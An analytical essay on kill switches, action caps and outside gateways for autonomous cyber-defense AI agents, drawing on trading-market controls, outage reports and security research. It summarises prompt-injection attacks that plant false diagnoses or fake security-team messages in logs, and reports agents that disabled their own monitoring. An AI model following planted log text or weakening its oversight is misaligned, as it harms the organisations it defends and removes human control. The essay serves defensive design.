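When harm is hard to predict, a company needs a way to stop its agent once the harm appears. Stopping a trading program is usually the cautious choice, because a program that sends no orders makes no new mistakes. Stopping a defense agent also prevents new mistakes, but an intruder can continue the attack while the agent is stopped.

### What a trading kill switch leaves behind

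A trading kill switch blocks new orders and cancels those still waiting at exchanges. The European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so staff can cancel one faulty program's orders without cancelling the rest. Compliance staff must at all times be able to use the switch or reach someone who can. Firms must also test every year that the switch and their other controls can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

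The switch may be most necessary when the firm's own systems are failing. FIA therefore wants exchanges to offer a way to view and cancel orders that doesn't depend on the trading connection. If the firm's whole network goes down, that channel may fail too, and the remaining safeguard is cancel-on-disconnect. The exchange might monitor a regular signal from the firm's system, known as a heartbeat, and try to cancel the orders from that connection when the signal stops. Orders from the firm's other connections stay in the market. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires EU exchanges to have their own kill function, which must be able to cancel a member's orders when the member asks for help because it is technically unable to cancel them itself.

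None of these controls reverses a completed trade. Suppose a faulty program has bought 50,000 shares at $20 and has orders waiting for 30,000 more. The switch cancels the waiting orders, but the firm still owns $1 million of shares it didn't want. If the price falls 3% while staff work out what happened, the firm loses $30,000. Someone has to decide whether to sell at once or gradually.

This is why some kill switches still allow orders that reduce risk. Such orders are easy to identify in trading, because selling shares that the firm already owns reduces what it stands to lose. On a network, it is less clear which actions reduce risk. Reconnecting a laptop, for example, reduces disruption to the business but increases the risk from an intruder.

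### Decisions to make before anyone uses the switch

If a gateway discards a stopped agent's queued commands, it can leave a multi-step action unfinished. To replace a stolen password that several programs share, for example, an agent might revoke the old password, create a new one and give it to each program. If someone stops the agent after the first step, none of those programs can log in. The company could have the gateway treat the sequence as one action and either finish or reverse it when someone stops the agent.

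Hosts the agent has already isolated correspond to the firm's unwanted shares. Reconnecting them all may let infected machines back onto the network, but leaving them all offline stops people with healthy machines from working. Staff need the gateway's log to see why the agent isolated each one. The isolated hosts still count toward the cap, so the agent may be able to isolate few others when it restarts.

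The company must also decide whether the gateway that limits the agent should fail open or fail closed. When a trading gateway fails closed, it rejects orders and the firm's position stays as it was. When a defense gateway fails closed, it rejects the agent's commands, so infected machines stay connected and the intruder can keep using them. If the gateway instead fails open, the agent can keep defending the network, but without a cap. One compromise would be a simple backup gateway with a much lower cap, such as 20 laptops and no servers.

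Finally, someone has to take over from the agent. That person needs the authority to isolate machines and a way to log in that doesn't depend on anything the agent might have cut off. Otherwise, if the agent has isolated the identity server, staff might not be able to reach the tools for reconnecting it.

### How fast intruders move

How long the agent can safely stay off depends on what the intruder does in the meantime. The most recent large datasets on attack speed come from companies that sell security services and benefit when customers worry about fast attacks.

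CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move beyond the first system they entered (the "breakout time"), 65% faster than in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of entry.

Criminal groups often divide the work, with one group breaking in and another using that access to deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, puts the median time between the break-in and this hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The main reason is that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools while breaking in. The figure therefore measures how soon the second group can start, not how soon it does any damage.

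Other intruders are slow. Mandiant reported that median dwell time, the time an intruder spends on a network before anyone detects it, rose from 11 days to 14, and was 122 days in espionage cases. Stopping an agent for ten minutes would probably make little difference against a spy who has been on the network for four months, but it could let a fast criminal group reach the backups.

### Weighing a false alarm against a real attack

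Suppose an agent suddenly isolates many machines, and staff don't know whether it is responding to an attack or making a mistake. Three estimates can help them decide whether to stop it:

- *q* is the chance that the burst is a false alarm;
- *c* is the cost per minute of letting the agent continue if it is a false alarm;
- *a* is the cost per minute of stopping the agent if the attack is real.

Letting the agent continue has an expected cost of *qc* per minute, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*a*. Staff should therefore stop it when:

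qc > (1 − q)a

This is the same as stopping when *q* is greater than a / (a + c).

Suppose the burst happens on a Tuesday morning, just after the agent received a new detection rule. Staff think there is a 70% chance of a false alarm. If the alarm is false, each further minute of isolations will cost $3,000 in lost work. If the attack is real, each minute without the agent will cost $2,000.

- **Continue:** 0.7 × $3,000 = $2,100 a minute
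- **Stop:** 0.3 × $2,000 = $600 a minute

They should stop the agent, and would be right to do so at any chance of a false alarm above 40%.

Suppose the same thing happens on a Sunday night, when hardly anyone is using the laptops. A false alarm then costs only $200 a minute, and the other estimates are the same.

- **Continue:** 0.7 × $200 = $140 a minute
- **Stop:** 0.3 × $2,000 = $600 a minute

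This time they should let it run, unless they are at least 91% sure that it is a false alarm.

*c* should include only new harm. Machines already offline cause the same harm whether or not the agent is stopped, unless stopping it also reconnects them. A company could estimate *q* from its own records. If 18 of the last 20 similar bursts were false alarms, 90% is a reasonable first estimate, provided an intruder isn't causing false alarms on purpose.

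The formula's weakest assumption is that *a* is constant. Many attacks get worse the longer they continue, so the tenth minute without an agent may be far more harmful than the first.

### A stop during a real attack on 10,000 hosts

The harm from stopping an agent can grow quickly. Suppose the agent at the company with 10,000 hosts can isolate 100 laptops a second, up to the cap of 200, this time with no limit per minute. A worm infects one laptop, and the number of infected laptops doubles every minute. The agent detects the worm after three minutes, when eight laptops are infected. Staff suspect another faulty rule and stop the agent before it isolates any of them.

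The table shows what happens when they turn it back on, assuming that the agent can then identify every infected machine:

| Length of the stop | Infected when the agent restarts | Isolated | Still infected and online |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 minutes | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 4 minutes | 128 | 128 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 256 | 200 | 56 |
| 10 minutes | 8,192 | 200 | 7,992 |
| 15 minutes | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 |

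The longest safe stop is a little over four and a half minutes. After a five-minute stop, the agent uses its whole cap and still leaves 56 infected laptops, which grow to more than 200 again within two minutes. A 15-minute pause, the length of a US market-wide trading halt, would lose the entire network. Raising the cap to 400 would extend the safe stop by only one minute, because the number of infected laptops doubles in that time.

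This example is deliberately harsh. A real worm would slow down as it ran out of machines to infect, and most intruders aren't worms. At the average pace in CrowdStrike's data, a criminal who had just broken in might still be on the first machine after the agent had been stopped for five minutes. But staff deciding whether to stop the agent may not know which kind of attack they are facing.

### Two failures at Cloudflare

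A stop can also fail for technical reasons. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors and filters out attacks, had two large outages in late 2025. In the first, software crashed when it reached a fixed limit, and a kill switch caused the second. Neither involved a defense agent, but both began with automated security tools.

The November 18 outage started in a Cloudflare model that scores whether each visitor is a bot. The model reads a file listing the features of web traffic it should consider. Cloudflare's software reserved memory for 200 features, although the model used only about 60. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates and took it over the limit. The software didn't handle the resulting error, so it crashed, and visitors to customers' websites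 saw error pages. An older version kept running but gave all traffic a score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots would have blocked many real people.

The system made a new file every five minutes, and at first some of the files were good, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. Staff suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to go down at the same time. The failures began at about 11:20 UTC. At 14:24, staff stopped the system from sending out new files, and traffic was mostly back to normal by 14:30.

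The limit of 200 correctly caught a file that was too large, but the software then crashed instead of rejecting the file and keeping the previous one. A company testing its own cap should therefore also check that the gateway can still process a release after rejecting a request.

Prince's list of remedies included more global kill switches. Seventeen days later, staff used an existing one and caused the second outage. They were protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, and wanted to turn off an internal testing tool that was getting in the way (Cloudflare, 2025). The switch had worked in earlier incidents, and staff followed the standard procedure, but they had never used it on a rule that ran other rules. The software skipped the rule as intended, then looked for the results the rule would have produced and failed when it couldn't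 find them.

The error had been in the code for years. The change reached Cloudflare's whole network within seconds, without a gradual rollout, and affected customers who accounted for 28% of its web traffic. Cloudflare fixed the problem in about 25 minutes. Similarly, if a company's login system waits for a risk score from the defense agent, turning off the agent might lock everyone out.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a blog post about reliability, still strongly favors kill switches, because every system will eventually behave unexpectedly and staff need ways to change it while it is running. That seems right, but a switch's past success is weak evidence that it will work on something new, so staff should test it on each kind of task the agent performs.

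### Google's red button

Google Cloud's kill switch worked on June 12, 2025, but slowly. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report in full. Two weeks before the outage, Google had added a feature, with a "red-button" to turn it off, to the program that checks whether each request to its services is authorized and within the customer's quota. On June 12, someone added a policy with blank fields, the data spread worldwide within seconds, and the program crashed repeatedly in every region.

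| Time since the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause |
| 25 minutes | The red button was ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The rollout was complete |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The worst-affected large region had fully recovered |

Engineers therefore spent three quarters of the first 40 minutes preparing and rolling out a fix they had already identified. A defense agent that took as long to stop could isolate all 10,000 hosts in the example in a small fraction of that time.

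The last delay came from restarting the program. In the larger regions, many copies started at once and overloaded the database they all relied on. Programs usually avoid this by waiting a random time before trying again, and by waiting longer after each failure, but this one didn't. A company that restarts agents in several offices could have the same problem if the agents all request the same backlog of alerts.

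Both companies also had trouble communicating or getting access during their outages. Google didn't post its first public report for about an hour because the outage had taken down its status system. At Cloudflare, security controls kept staff from some of the tools they needed, and some internal systems depended on others that were also down, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup access to 18 important services and practiced using it with more than 200 staff. The repairs also carried some risk, since Cloudflare (2026) traces another outage, on February 20, to a change meant to replace a risky manual process with an automatic one.

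Google planned to make its checking program fail open, so that customers' requests would still go through if a check failed. Cloudflare now prefers to "fail stale", or use the last configuration that worked. If there isn't one, it fails open or closed depending on the service. A defense agent could safely use old data for some purposes but not all. Yesterday's detection rules are probably good enough for an hour, but an old count of isolated machines could let the agent go well over its cap.

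### Britain's advice to "pull the plug"

The NCSC issued interim advice on autonomous AI agents on August 20, 2026 (MLex, *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning*, 2026), after several incidents in which agents acted without authorization. In July, a government-backed safety assessment found 19 cases across 10 test runs of agents taking actions that involved real people or organizations, according to CIR Magazine.

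The NCSC says that organizations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, so staff should also be able to quickly cut its network access and block its communication with the AI model it runs on. This makes sense for a defense agent because it may have started other programs that keep running after it stops. But an agent without network access can't undo its own actions, so staff need a separate tool to reconnect machines it disconnected, much as FIA wants traders to have a separate way to cancel orders.

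Other parts of the advice would make an agent easier to stop. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, which would let staff revoke one agent's access without affecting the others. It also recommends credentials that expire as soon as is practical, so any that staff fail to revoke will soon stop working.

The NCSC suggests that organizations may want to run early experiments during office hours, when more people are watching, and move to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This advice is compatible with the Sunday example, in which a false alarm did so little harm that staff should let the agent run, although the two seem to conflict. The judgment in that example depends on a reasonable estimate of how often the agent is wrong, and supervised daytime use is a good way to get one.

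The advice covers AI agents in general. For most of them, an unnecessary stop only delays work, so stopping at the first sign of trouble is sensible. But a defense agent needs a backup plan for the minutes when it is off.

### Alternatives to a full stop

Staff could slow the agent down while they investigate. Suppose they limit it to ten isolations a minute, starting immediately. If the worm has infected eight laptops, the agent isolates all of them in the first batch. If the burst was a false alarm, it wrongly isolates 50 laptops in five minutes:

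| Response for five minutes | If it is a false alarm | If the worm has infected 8 laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, cap of 200 | 200 wrongly isolated | Contained |
| Ten isolations a minute | 50 wrongly isolated | Contained |
| Full stop | 0 wrongly isolated | 256 infected |

As in the earlier worm example, a slow agent that isolates ten laptops a minute can't keep pace if more than 20 are already infected. It would also do badly if a faulty rule and a real worm arrived together, because it might use its ten isolations on healthy machines.

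Another option is to replace the agent with a fixed playbook until staff finish investigating. The playbook might isolate a laptop only when two separate sensors report the same known malware. It would still stop familiar attacks, and a fault in one detection rule would not trigger it. But a playbook can be more disruptive than the agent, as the fixed rules were in the tests by Nyberg and colleagues. Returning to an earlier version of the agent is also risky, as Knight Capital found when it removed new code and spread the fault.

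A company could also make the agent's actions expire unless someone renews them. As with cancel-on-disconnect, an action would then end when whatever was responsible for it disappears. Suppose an agent wrongly isolates 200 laptops just before staff stop it. If one technician reconnects them by hand at three minutes each, the last person waits ten hours, and the users lose about 1,000 hours of work in total. If each isolation expires after 30 minutes, they lose at most 100 hours, and the technician doesn't have to reconnect any laptops.

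Infected laptops could come back online too. One would be enough to restart the worm, which would pass 200 infections in less than eight minutes. Expiry therefore suits mild actions best, such as slowing a connection or blocking an outside address. The gateway could keep renewing a machine's isolation as long as a second sensor still showed signs of infection, whether or not the agent was running. The company should also stagger the expiry times. If 200 laptops reconnected in the same second, they could overload the login server, much as Google's restarting programs overloaded its database.

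## Whether attackers can exploit the limits

An intruder who works out how a company limits its defense agent may be able to exploit those limits. Markets also have adversaries, although the failures at Knight Capital and Citigroup were accidents.

### Market manipulators and network intruders

Some traders mislead others by spoofing, which means placing orders they intend to cancel before anyone fills them. Someone who wants to sell 1,000 shares might first place large orders to buy just below the current price. Other traders' programs detect what looks like strong demand and raise their bids. The spoofer sells to them at the higher price and cancels the fake orders. In 2016 the British trader Navinder Singh Sarao pleaded guilty in a US court to spoofing the E-mini, the futures contract at the center of the 2010 Flash Crash.

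Traders profit from rules they expect others to follow. If many investors have left stop-loss orders just below $50, a trader who pushes the price down to $49.90 can set off automatic selling and buy the shares cheaply. An intruder who knows what triggers a defense agent can exploit the agent's response in much the same way.

A market manipulator usually wants money and can collect it only if the market keeps working, but an intruder may want to cause an outage. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026), one of an attacker's goals is to make the agent act against a harmless machine, so that the company takes down its own service.

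Market manipulators are also easier to trace than network intruders, because each order reaches the exchange under a broker's identifier. Tracing them can still take years, and US authorities didn't charge Sarao until 2015. But a company may never learn who broke into its network, so fear of punishment deters intruders much less.

### Using up the agent's allowance

If a company lets its agent isolate 200 hosts at a time, an intruder who causes 200 false alarms can leave the agent unable to isolate a machine that is really under attack. The intruder needs a way to cause false alarms on demand, which researchers have demonstrated in the laboratory. Ahsan and Liu (2026), in *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, altered harmless messages from an industrial sensor and ran them through four machine-learning attack detectors. All four had classified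 the original messages correctly. One misclassified 80% of the altered messages as attacks, and the other three misclassified all of them. The attacker must already control a device on the network, and the experiment covered only unencrypted traffic. Retraining the detectors on the altered messages fixed the problem but made them much worse at recognizing several kinds of real attack.

Ahsan and Liu then simulated analysts who could investigate 120 alerts an hour. False alarms made up as much as 16% of the alerts and delayed genuine alerts by up to about two hours a day. That figure seems to be the combined wait of more than 2,000 genuine alerts, so the average delay was only a few seconds. But the simulation never gave the analysts more alerts than they could handle, as a determined intruder might. Reaching a cap is also worse than having a queue, because the agent can't isolate anything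 else until staff reconnect a machine or raise the cap.

On a busy network, ordinary alerts might use up most of the allowance before an intruder does anything. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a real security operations center that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. An agent that isolated one machine for every 100 alerts would try to isolate at least 240 machines a day.

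There seems to be no published test in which an attacker used up a defense agent's action limit. The closest evidence from a live system concerns China's Great Firewall, which inspects and blocks internet traffic. In *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, Zohaib, Zao and colleagues (2025) found that the firewall blocked fewer forbidden connections as they sent it more encrypted messages to inspect. Random data of the same length had no such effect, so the cause was probably decryption rather than network congestion. The firewall ran short of computing capacity rather than reaching a limit that someone had set. AI agents can also run out of computing resources. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes tests that found 36 previously unknown flaws of this kind in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents.

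### Dividing and hiding the limit

The most direct defense is to divide the cap. Say the company with 10,000 hosts has four offices and a cap of 200 points, and an intruder can cause any number of false alarms on the laptops in one office:

| How the company divides the cap | Points spent on false alarms | Points left for a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| One cap for everything | 200 | 0 |
| 50 points for each office | 50 | 150, in the other three offices |
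| 100 of the 200 points reserved for servers | 100 | 100, enough for one critical server or ten ordinary ones |

Dividing the cap has the same drawback as dividing a customer's credit threshold among exchanges. Responding to a real worm in one office would use up that office's 50 points while the other 150 went unused.

Koutidis and colleagues also limit how many actions their system takes in each cycle, and make it wait before the same detection rule can act on the same target again. The wait keeps a burst of identical alerts from using up the cycle's actions.

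Limits on each source of alerts can also help. *BALLAST* (2026), a design for protecting industrial control systems, blocks a source for five minutes if it sends more than ten suspicious probes within a minute. A patient attacker can return from a new address, so the block slows the attack but doesn't end it.

The repeated-execution throttle needs a change because intruders can exploit it. If a detection rule can't isolate anything after 50 uses, an intruder can trigger it 50 times and then launch the attack the rule was written to catch. After the 50th use, the gateway could instead require confirmation from a second sensor, so the rule would still work, but more slowly.

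A company can also keep its limits secret, which probably helps but isn't a reliable defense. US exchanges, by contrast, publish the thresholds for their trading halts, which makes a magnet effect possible. The company could also pick a new cap at random each day, between 150 and 250 points, so that an intruder who caused 200 false alarms on laptops would have only about an even chance of using it up. But the intruder might find the limit by watching for when isolations stop, and the company would have to accept a worst case of 250 points instead of 200.

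Circuit breakers have a similar weakness. If the breaker stops the agent after a burst of isolations, an intruder can cause the burst and attack while the agent is stopped. A breaker that suspends only the rule that triggered the isolations, or slows the agent, gives the intruder less to gain.

### Provoking the agent into cutting off healthy systems

Intruders can take down a login server without attacking it directly if they can trick the defense agent into isolating it. Attackers have already exploited automatic responses this way in practice. In October 2024, someone sent out what looked like scans for weaknesses, using the forged addresses of servers in Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides its users' identities. These messages set off automatic complaints to the companies hosting the servers. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) reports that a few of the servers went offline temporarily,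 though Tor's users noticed nothing. A server operator commented on the post that one hosting company had asked questions first, while another shut the server down immediately.

Zohaib and colleagues tested a stronger version on the Great Firewall, using only their own computers as victims. When the firewall detects a certain kind of forbidden request, it blocks traffic between the sender and the recipient for about three minutes. The researchers rented servers in 32 Amazon regions outside China and forged forbidden requests that appeared to come from those servers. Over 30 minutes, 17 of the servers lost most of the messages they sent to a computer in Guangzhou, seven lost roughly half, and eight lost none. Of the 360 messages sent from London, 12 arrived.

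Both cases show that an automatic block can harm whoever an attacker chooses to impersonate. However, neither involved an AI agent, and both relied on forged addresses, which work less well inside a company that checks each machine's identity.

Errors in a weighted cap are more serious when an attacker can choose which machines the agent isolates. A faulty rule hits important machines only by chance, but an intruder can look for the machine whose weight most understates its importance. If a company has two identity servers with a weight of 100 each, an intruder who provokes the agent into isolating both uses exactly 200 points and locks everyone out. This is another reason to require human approval before the agent isolates such servers.

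For other disruptive actions, the gateway can require independent confirmation. Zohaib and colleagues suggest that the firewall could wait for signs of a real two-way connection before blocking it, but they add that this would take much more computing and that an attacker could forge both sides of the connection. Confirmation therefore works best when the second source is hard for the same intruder to fake.

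Requiring evidence to persist can also remove many ordinary false alarms. *SweepSketch* (2026), a detector for floods of traffic aimed at many addresses at once, used confirmation and cooling-off steps to reduce 1,164 raw alarms to 44 during eight hours of harmless traffic. Nobody was trying to fool the detector in this test, so the steps might be less effective against an intruder who kept up the deception.

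If the agent needs two sensors to agree before it isolates a server, an intruder can keep the server online by disabling one of them. The company might let the agent take milder actions, such as slowing a connection, based on a single sensor.

### Misleading a language model through its logs

An intruder can also plant text in the logs that a language-model agent reads, because logs record web requests and attempted usernames even if the attack fails. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted text in simulated logs and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to classify attacks, summarize them or recommend a response. They tested 48 combinations of attack, defense and task, with 120 malicious log entries in each.

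Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions never worked on the classification task. When the planted text claimed to come from the security team, the model labeled 68% of those attacks harmless without protection, and 15% when its instructions marked the log fields as untrusted data. Across all tasks and attacks, planted text succeeded 26.6% of the time without protection and 11.8% with the strongest defense.

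In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues had more success against agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. They planted a false explanation of a fault and a plausible but harmful repair, such as reverting a program to a version with a known security flaw. The agents chose the harmful repair in 90% of 180 trials. Ten standard planted commands all failed, even in the setup where the agents were easiest to fool. A false diagnosis may be harder to resist because the agent can accept it while still trying to do its job.

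Both experiments took place in laboratories and used models well behind those on sale in late 2026. Newer models may be harder to fool. In the experiment by Pasquini and colleagues, the attack succeeded in 96% of trials with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1.

Pasquini and colleagues blocked their own attack by filtering the logs before the agents read them, removing text that outsiders could have written. The agents still repaired faults about as well, because that work rarely requires such text. A security agent would lose more from this filtering, since the attacker's text is often the evidence of the attack.

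Koutidis and colleagues kept the text but had a language model screen it for planted instructions. This raised the share of 200 examples detected from 25% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless log entries. The median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Most of the examples came from public collections of requests designed to make chatbots misbehave, so the result is weak evidence that the screen would catch a plausible false diagnosis.

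The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends checking important outputs against several sources and having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions. A second agent's approval helps only if the two agents tend to make different mistakes. If planted text fools each agent 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, it fools both only 1% of the time. But if both use the same model and read the same log, it may fool both nearly 10% of the time. A gateway that checks a separate sensor is probably a better safeguard than a second agent that reads the same log.

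### What a cap does when an intruder controls the agent

Because no screen catches everything, *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. A cap is most valuable here because it limits a hijacked agent as tightly as a mistaken one. In the earlier example, an intruder who controlled the agent would be held to the same 200 points as a faulty rule. The intruder can't get the gateway to allow more, as long as the agent can't change its own limits.

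A cap restricts only the actions it counts. The harmful repairs in the experiment by Pasquini and colleagues changed software and settings, so a cap on how many machines the agent can isolate would have allowed all of them. Koutidis and colleagues avoid much of this problem by restricting the agent to a fixed list of six kinds of action, including blocking an address and disabling a user. The agent chooses an action and a target, and separate software writes the command.

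In a small live test, the agent received 54 simulated alerts and proposed 41 actions, none of which ran, because all required human approval. When the alerts pointed to a misused account, it never proposed disabling the account and four times proposed blocking an address instead. The software checks whether a target is correctly formatted, but not whether it is the right one. A correctly written address for the company's own payroll server would pass, so the company still needs a cap on how many addresses the agent can block and a list of those it must never block.

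Neither control helps if planted text persuades the agent to do nothing, which was usually the attacker's aim in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment. A fixed playbook that responds to known malware without reading free text could still contain some of those attacks.

An adversary therefore strengthens the argument that a cap limits the worst case, but weakens the argument that a capped agent can still defend the network well. Raising the cap from 200 to 400 points means an intruder must cause twice as many false alarms to use it up, but also lets a hijacked agent do twice as much damage. Dividing the cap among offices reduces this tradeoff. If each of the four offices gets 50 points, the intruder has to cause false alarms in all of them to use up the cap, and a hijacked agent still can't use more than 200 points in total.

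## Who sets the limits and whether the agent can change them

A 200-point cap constrains a hijacked agent only if the agent can't raise the cap. Trading regulators faced a milder version of this problem because customers who wanted to trade more had a reason to loosen their own limits. The regulators responded with rules about who may set a limit, who reviews it and who is liable when it fails.

### The broker's "direct and exclusive control"

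The Market Access Rule requires a broker to keep its risk controls under its "direct and exclusive control". The SEC explains that the broker's own staff must be able to monitor the controls in real time, and only they may decide to adjust them. The broker can buy the software from another company and run it on that company's premises, as long as that company is independent of the customers whose orders the software checks. Customers may add stricter limits of their own, but the broker can't rely on them.

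In comments on the draft rule, one firm argued that customers' technology can work just as well, and another that the delay from an independent system "could destroy the business model" for certain arrangements. The SEC kept the requirement because it didn't want customers to "police themselves". It also said it would look at the substance of a supplier's independence, so a supplier with no ownership tie to the customer still fails the test if the two have a business relationship that could interfere with the controls.

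In June 2014 the SEC (2014) accused the broker Wedbush of failing to keep this control. According to Newman, Mitchell and colleagues in *Recent regulatory developments provide some clarifications regarding the market access rule*, the SEC alleged that Wedbush let customers choose and change some of their own risk settings. The customers had leased the trading platforms themselves, so Wedbush had no contract with the providers. According to the SEC (2014), Wedbush admitted wrongdoing that November, paid a $2.44 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant.

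A company that subscribes to a defense agent could easily end up in Wedbush's position if the vendor sets the cap and can change it remotely. Brokers still make a similar mistake. The *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) from FINRA, which supervises US brokers, lists firms that let an exchange set their thresholds without the firms' involvement. It also lists firms that changed limits during the day without approval or had no procedure for reversing a temporary increase.

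### Annual review, certification and fines

A broker must review its controls at least once a year, following written procedures, and document the review. Its chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Commenters suggested that a chief risk officer or an outside firm should sign instead, but the SEC wanted the most senior manager to be responsible.

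The signature doesn't guarantee much by itself. Newman and colleagues note that Knight's certificate did not expressly state that its controls complied with the rule. FINRA still finds firms that can't show which systems and thresholds they reviewed. It recommends asking whether the settings would stop a mistaken order in different situations, such as a large order for a rarely traded stock. Merrill Lynch's reviews missed this question. For a defense agent, the equivalent question would be what happens if a faulty rule hits the login servers first. Requiring the chief executive to sign the answer gives them some reason to make sure someone has asked the question.

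Fines are probably a weaker incentive than they seem. Knight's $12 million penalty was less than 3% of what it lost on the day, so the loss itself was a much stronger reason to avoid the error. Penalties matter more when other people bear the harm. A company whose agent disconnects its own office staff bears most of the damage itself, but a badly chosen cap at a hospital would harm patients, who have no say in it.

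### Candidates for an outside gateway

An exchange provides a second check that the broker doesn't run. Some commenters wanted exchanges to take over certain checks, so that every order on a market would get the same treatment. The SEC let exchanges add their own checks but kept the main responsibility with brokers.

A company that runs a defense agent is more like a broker trading with its own money. It benefits from the agent, sets the limit and enforces it, so without an outside check it polices itself. Several outsiders could do part of the job:

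| Candidate | Could it block an action beforehand? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The organization itself | Yes, if it builds a gateway | Checks its own agent |
| The agent's vendor | Yes, within its own product | Can't count other vendors' agents |
| Cloud or identity provider | Yes, for the servers and accounts it hosts | Can't see equipment on the premises |
| Insurer | No, but it can require a cap as a condition of cover | Usually learns about failures from claims |
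| Regulator | No, but it can require a cap, inspect and fine | Inspects only occasionally |

The cloud or identity provider is the closest equivalent to an exchange. If a company rents its servers and login service, the agent can shut down a server or lock an account only by sending the provider a command. The provider could enforce its own limit, such as 50 account locks an hour, even if the company's own gateway allowed more.

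Equipment on the premises may have no such checkpoint. When an agent uses an office firewall to cut off a factory's machines, the command never leaves the building. The company could route it through an outside gateway, but that would add delay, and the agent couldn't contain an attack if the internet connection failed.

Separate gateways also don't share their totals unless someone connects them, so the company would have to divide its cap among them, as a broker can divide a customer's credit limit among exchanges. The company might split a cap of 200 points into 100 at its own gateway, 60 at its cloud provider and 40 at its identity provider.

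The agent's vendor probably knows best how the agent fails. But the vendor also wants its agent to look effective, and a low cap makes the agent look slow. By analogy with the SEC's independence test, a vendor shouldn't supply the only gateway for its own agent. This standard would be hard to meet because some large companies sell the login service, the security tools and the agent together.

An insurer that covers both break-ins and outages has a reason to want a cap on the agent's actions that is neither too tight nor too loose, while one that covers only break-ins may prefer no cap at all. Neither can act as a gateway, which has to block an excessive action before it happens. SEC staff don't accept controls that let an excessive order out and then try to cancel it, and an insurer usually learns of a mistaken isolation long after it happens.

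### An agent that can reach its own limits

Knight's router sent millions of orders because no limit stopped it. Like other conventional trading algorithms, it did not try to bypass limits. The people around such programs sometimes do, like the Goldman Sachs employee who repeatedly lifted blocks. A capable AI agent with administrator rights has the program's speed and some of the employee's ability to change the controls.

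In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their behavior, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A defense agent could misread its instructions in a similar way without trying to escape control. It might have more opportunities to weaken its monitoring, because changing security settings is part of its job.

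Telling the agent not to change its cap is therefore too weak a safeguard. The cap has to be on a system that the agent doesn't administer, behind credentials that it can't obtain or reset. Indirect control counts too. In this diagram, each arrow points to something that the item before it can change:

```
agent ---> identity server ---> gateway staff's accounts ---> the cap
```

This agent has no permission to edit the cap, but it manages the server that decides who can log in as the gateway's staff. In effect, it controls its own limit. A company can look for such chains in much the same way as it would count the users affected by an isolation:

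1. List every system and account that the agent can change.
2. Add everything that those systems and accounts can change.
3. Repeat the second step until the list stops growing.
4. Check whether the list includes the gateway, its limits, its log or the kill switch.

If it does, the company has to break the chain. It could give the gateway's staff separate accounts outside the main directory and run the gateway on a machine that the agent can't update or restart. A missing arrow makes the design look safer than it is, as with the dependency map.

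The agent also shouldn't hold administrator credentials for the firewall and other security tools. The gateway should hold them, and the agent should only send it requests. Otherwise the agent could send commands directly to the firewall, and the gateway would never count them.

Separating the agent from the gateway is hard because it takes away some of the work the company wanted the agent to do. A defense agent may manage accounts, install updates and change firewall rules throughout the company, and the gateway depends on all three. Excluding the gateway leaves a small area that the agent doesn't defend, and an intruder who got in there could raise the cap, or set it to zero so that the agent couldn't isolate anything. Staff or a separate fixed playbook would have to protect that area, though the agent could still read the gateway's logs and raise an alert.

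Even this much separation may be unrealistic for a small company. If one person administers everything through one account and the agent uses that account, the agent can change its own limits. Such a company would probably do better to have an outside provider run the gateway, or to let the agent only recommend actions.

The SEC lets customers tighten their own limits but not loosen the broker's. A company could make a similar exception for an agent, letting it lower its own cap but requiring two people to raise it. A hijacked agent could lower its cap to stop containing attacks, but it could also stop by sending no requests. If several agents share one total cap, each should be able to lower only its own share.

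The SEC doesn't let brokers rely on controls that a customer designed, built or maintains. By the same reasoning, a defense agent shouldn't write or update the gateway software that limits it.

### What the law requires in late 2026

No US or EU law appears to require a numerical cap on the actions of a defense agent. Several laws impose more general duties, and they apply to different organizations:

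| Instrument | Legal force | Who it applies to | Cap on containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Makers and users of AI, with the main duties for high-risk systems | Not required |
| NIS2 | Law, through national legislation | Mostly medium and large organizations in important sectors | Not required |
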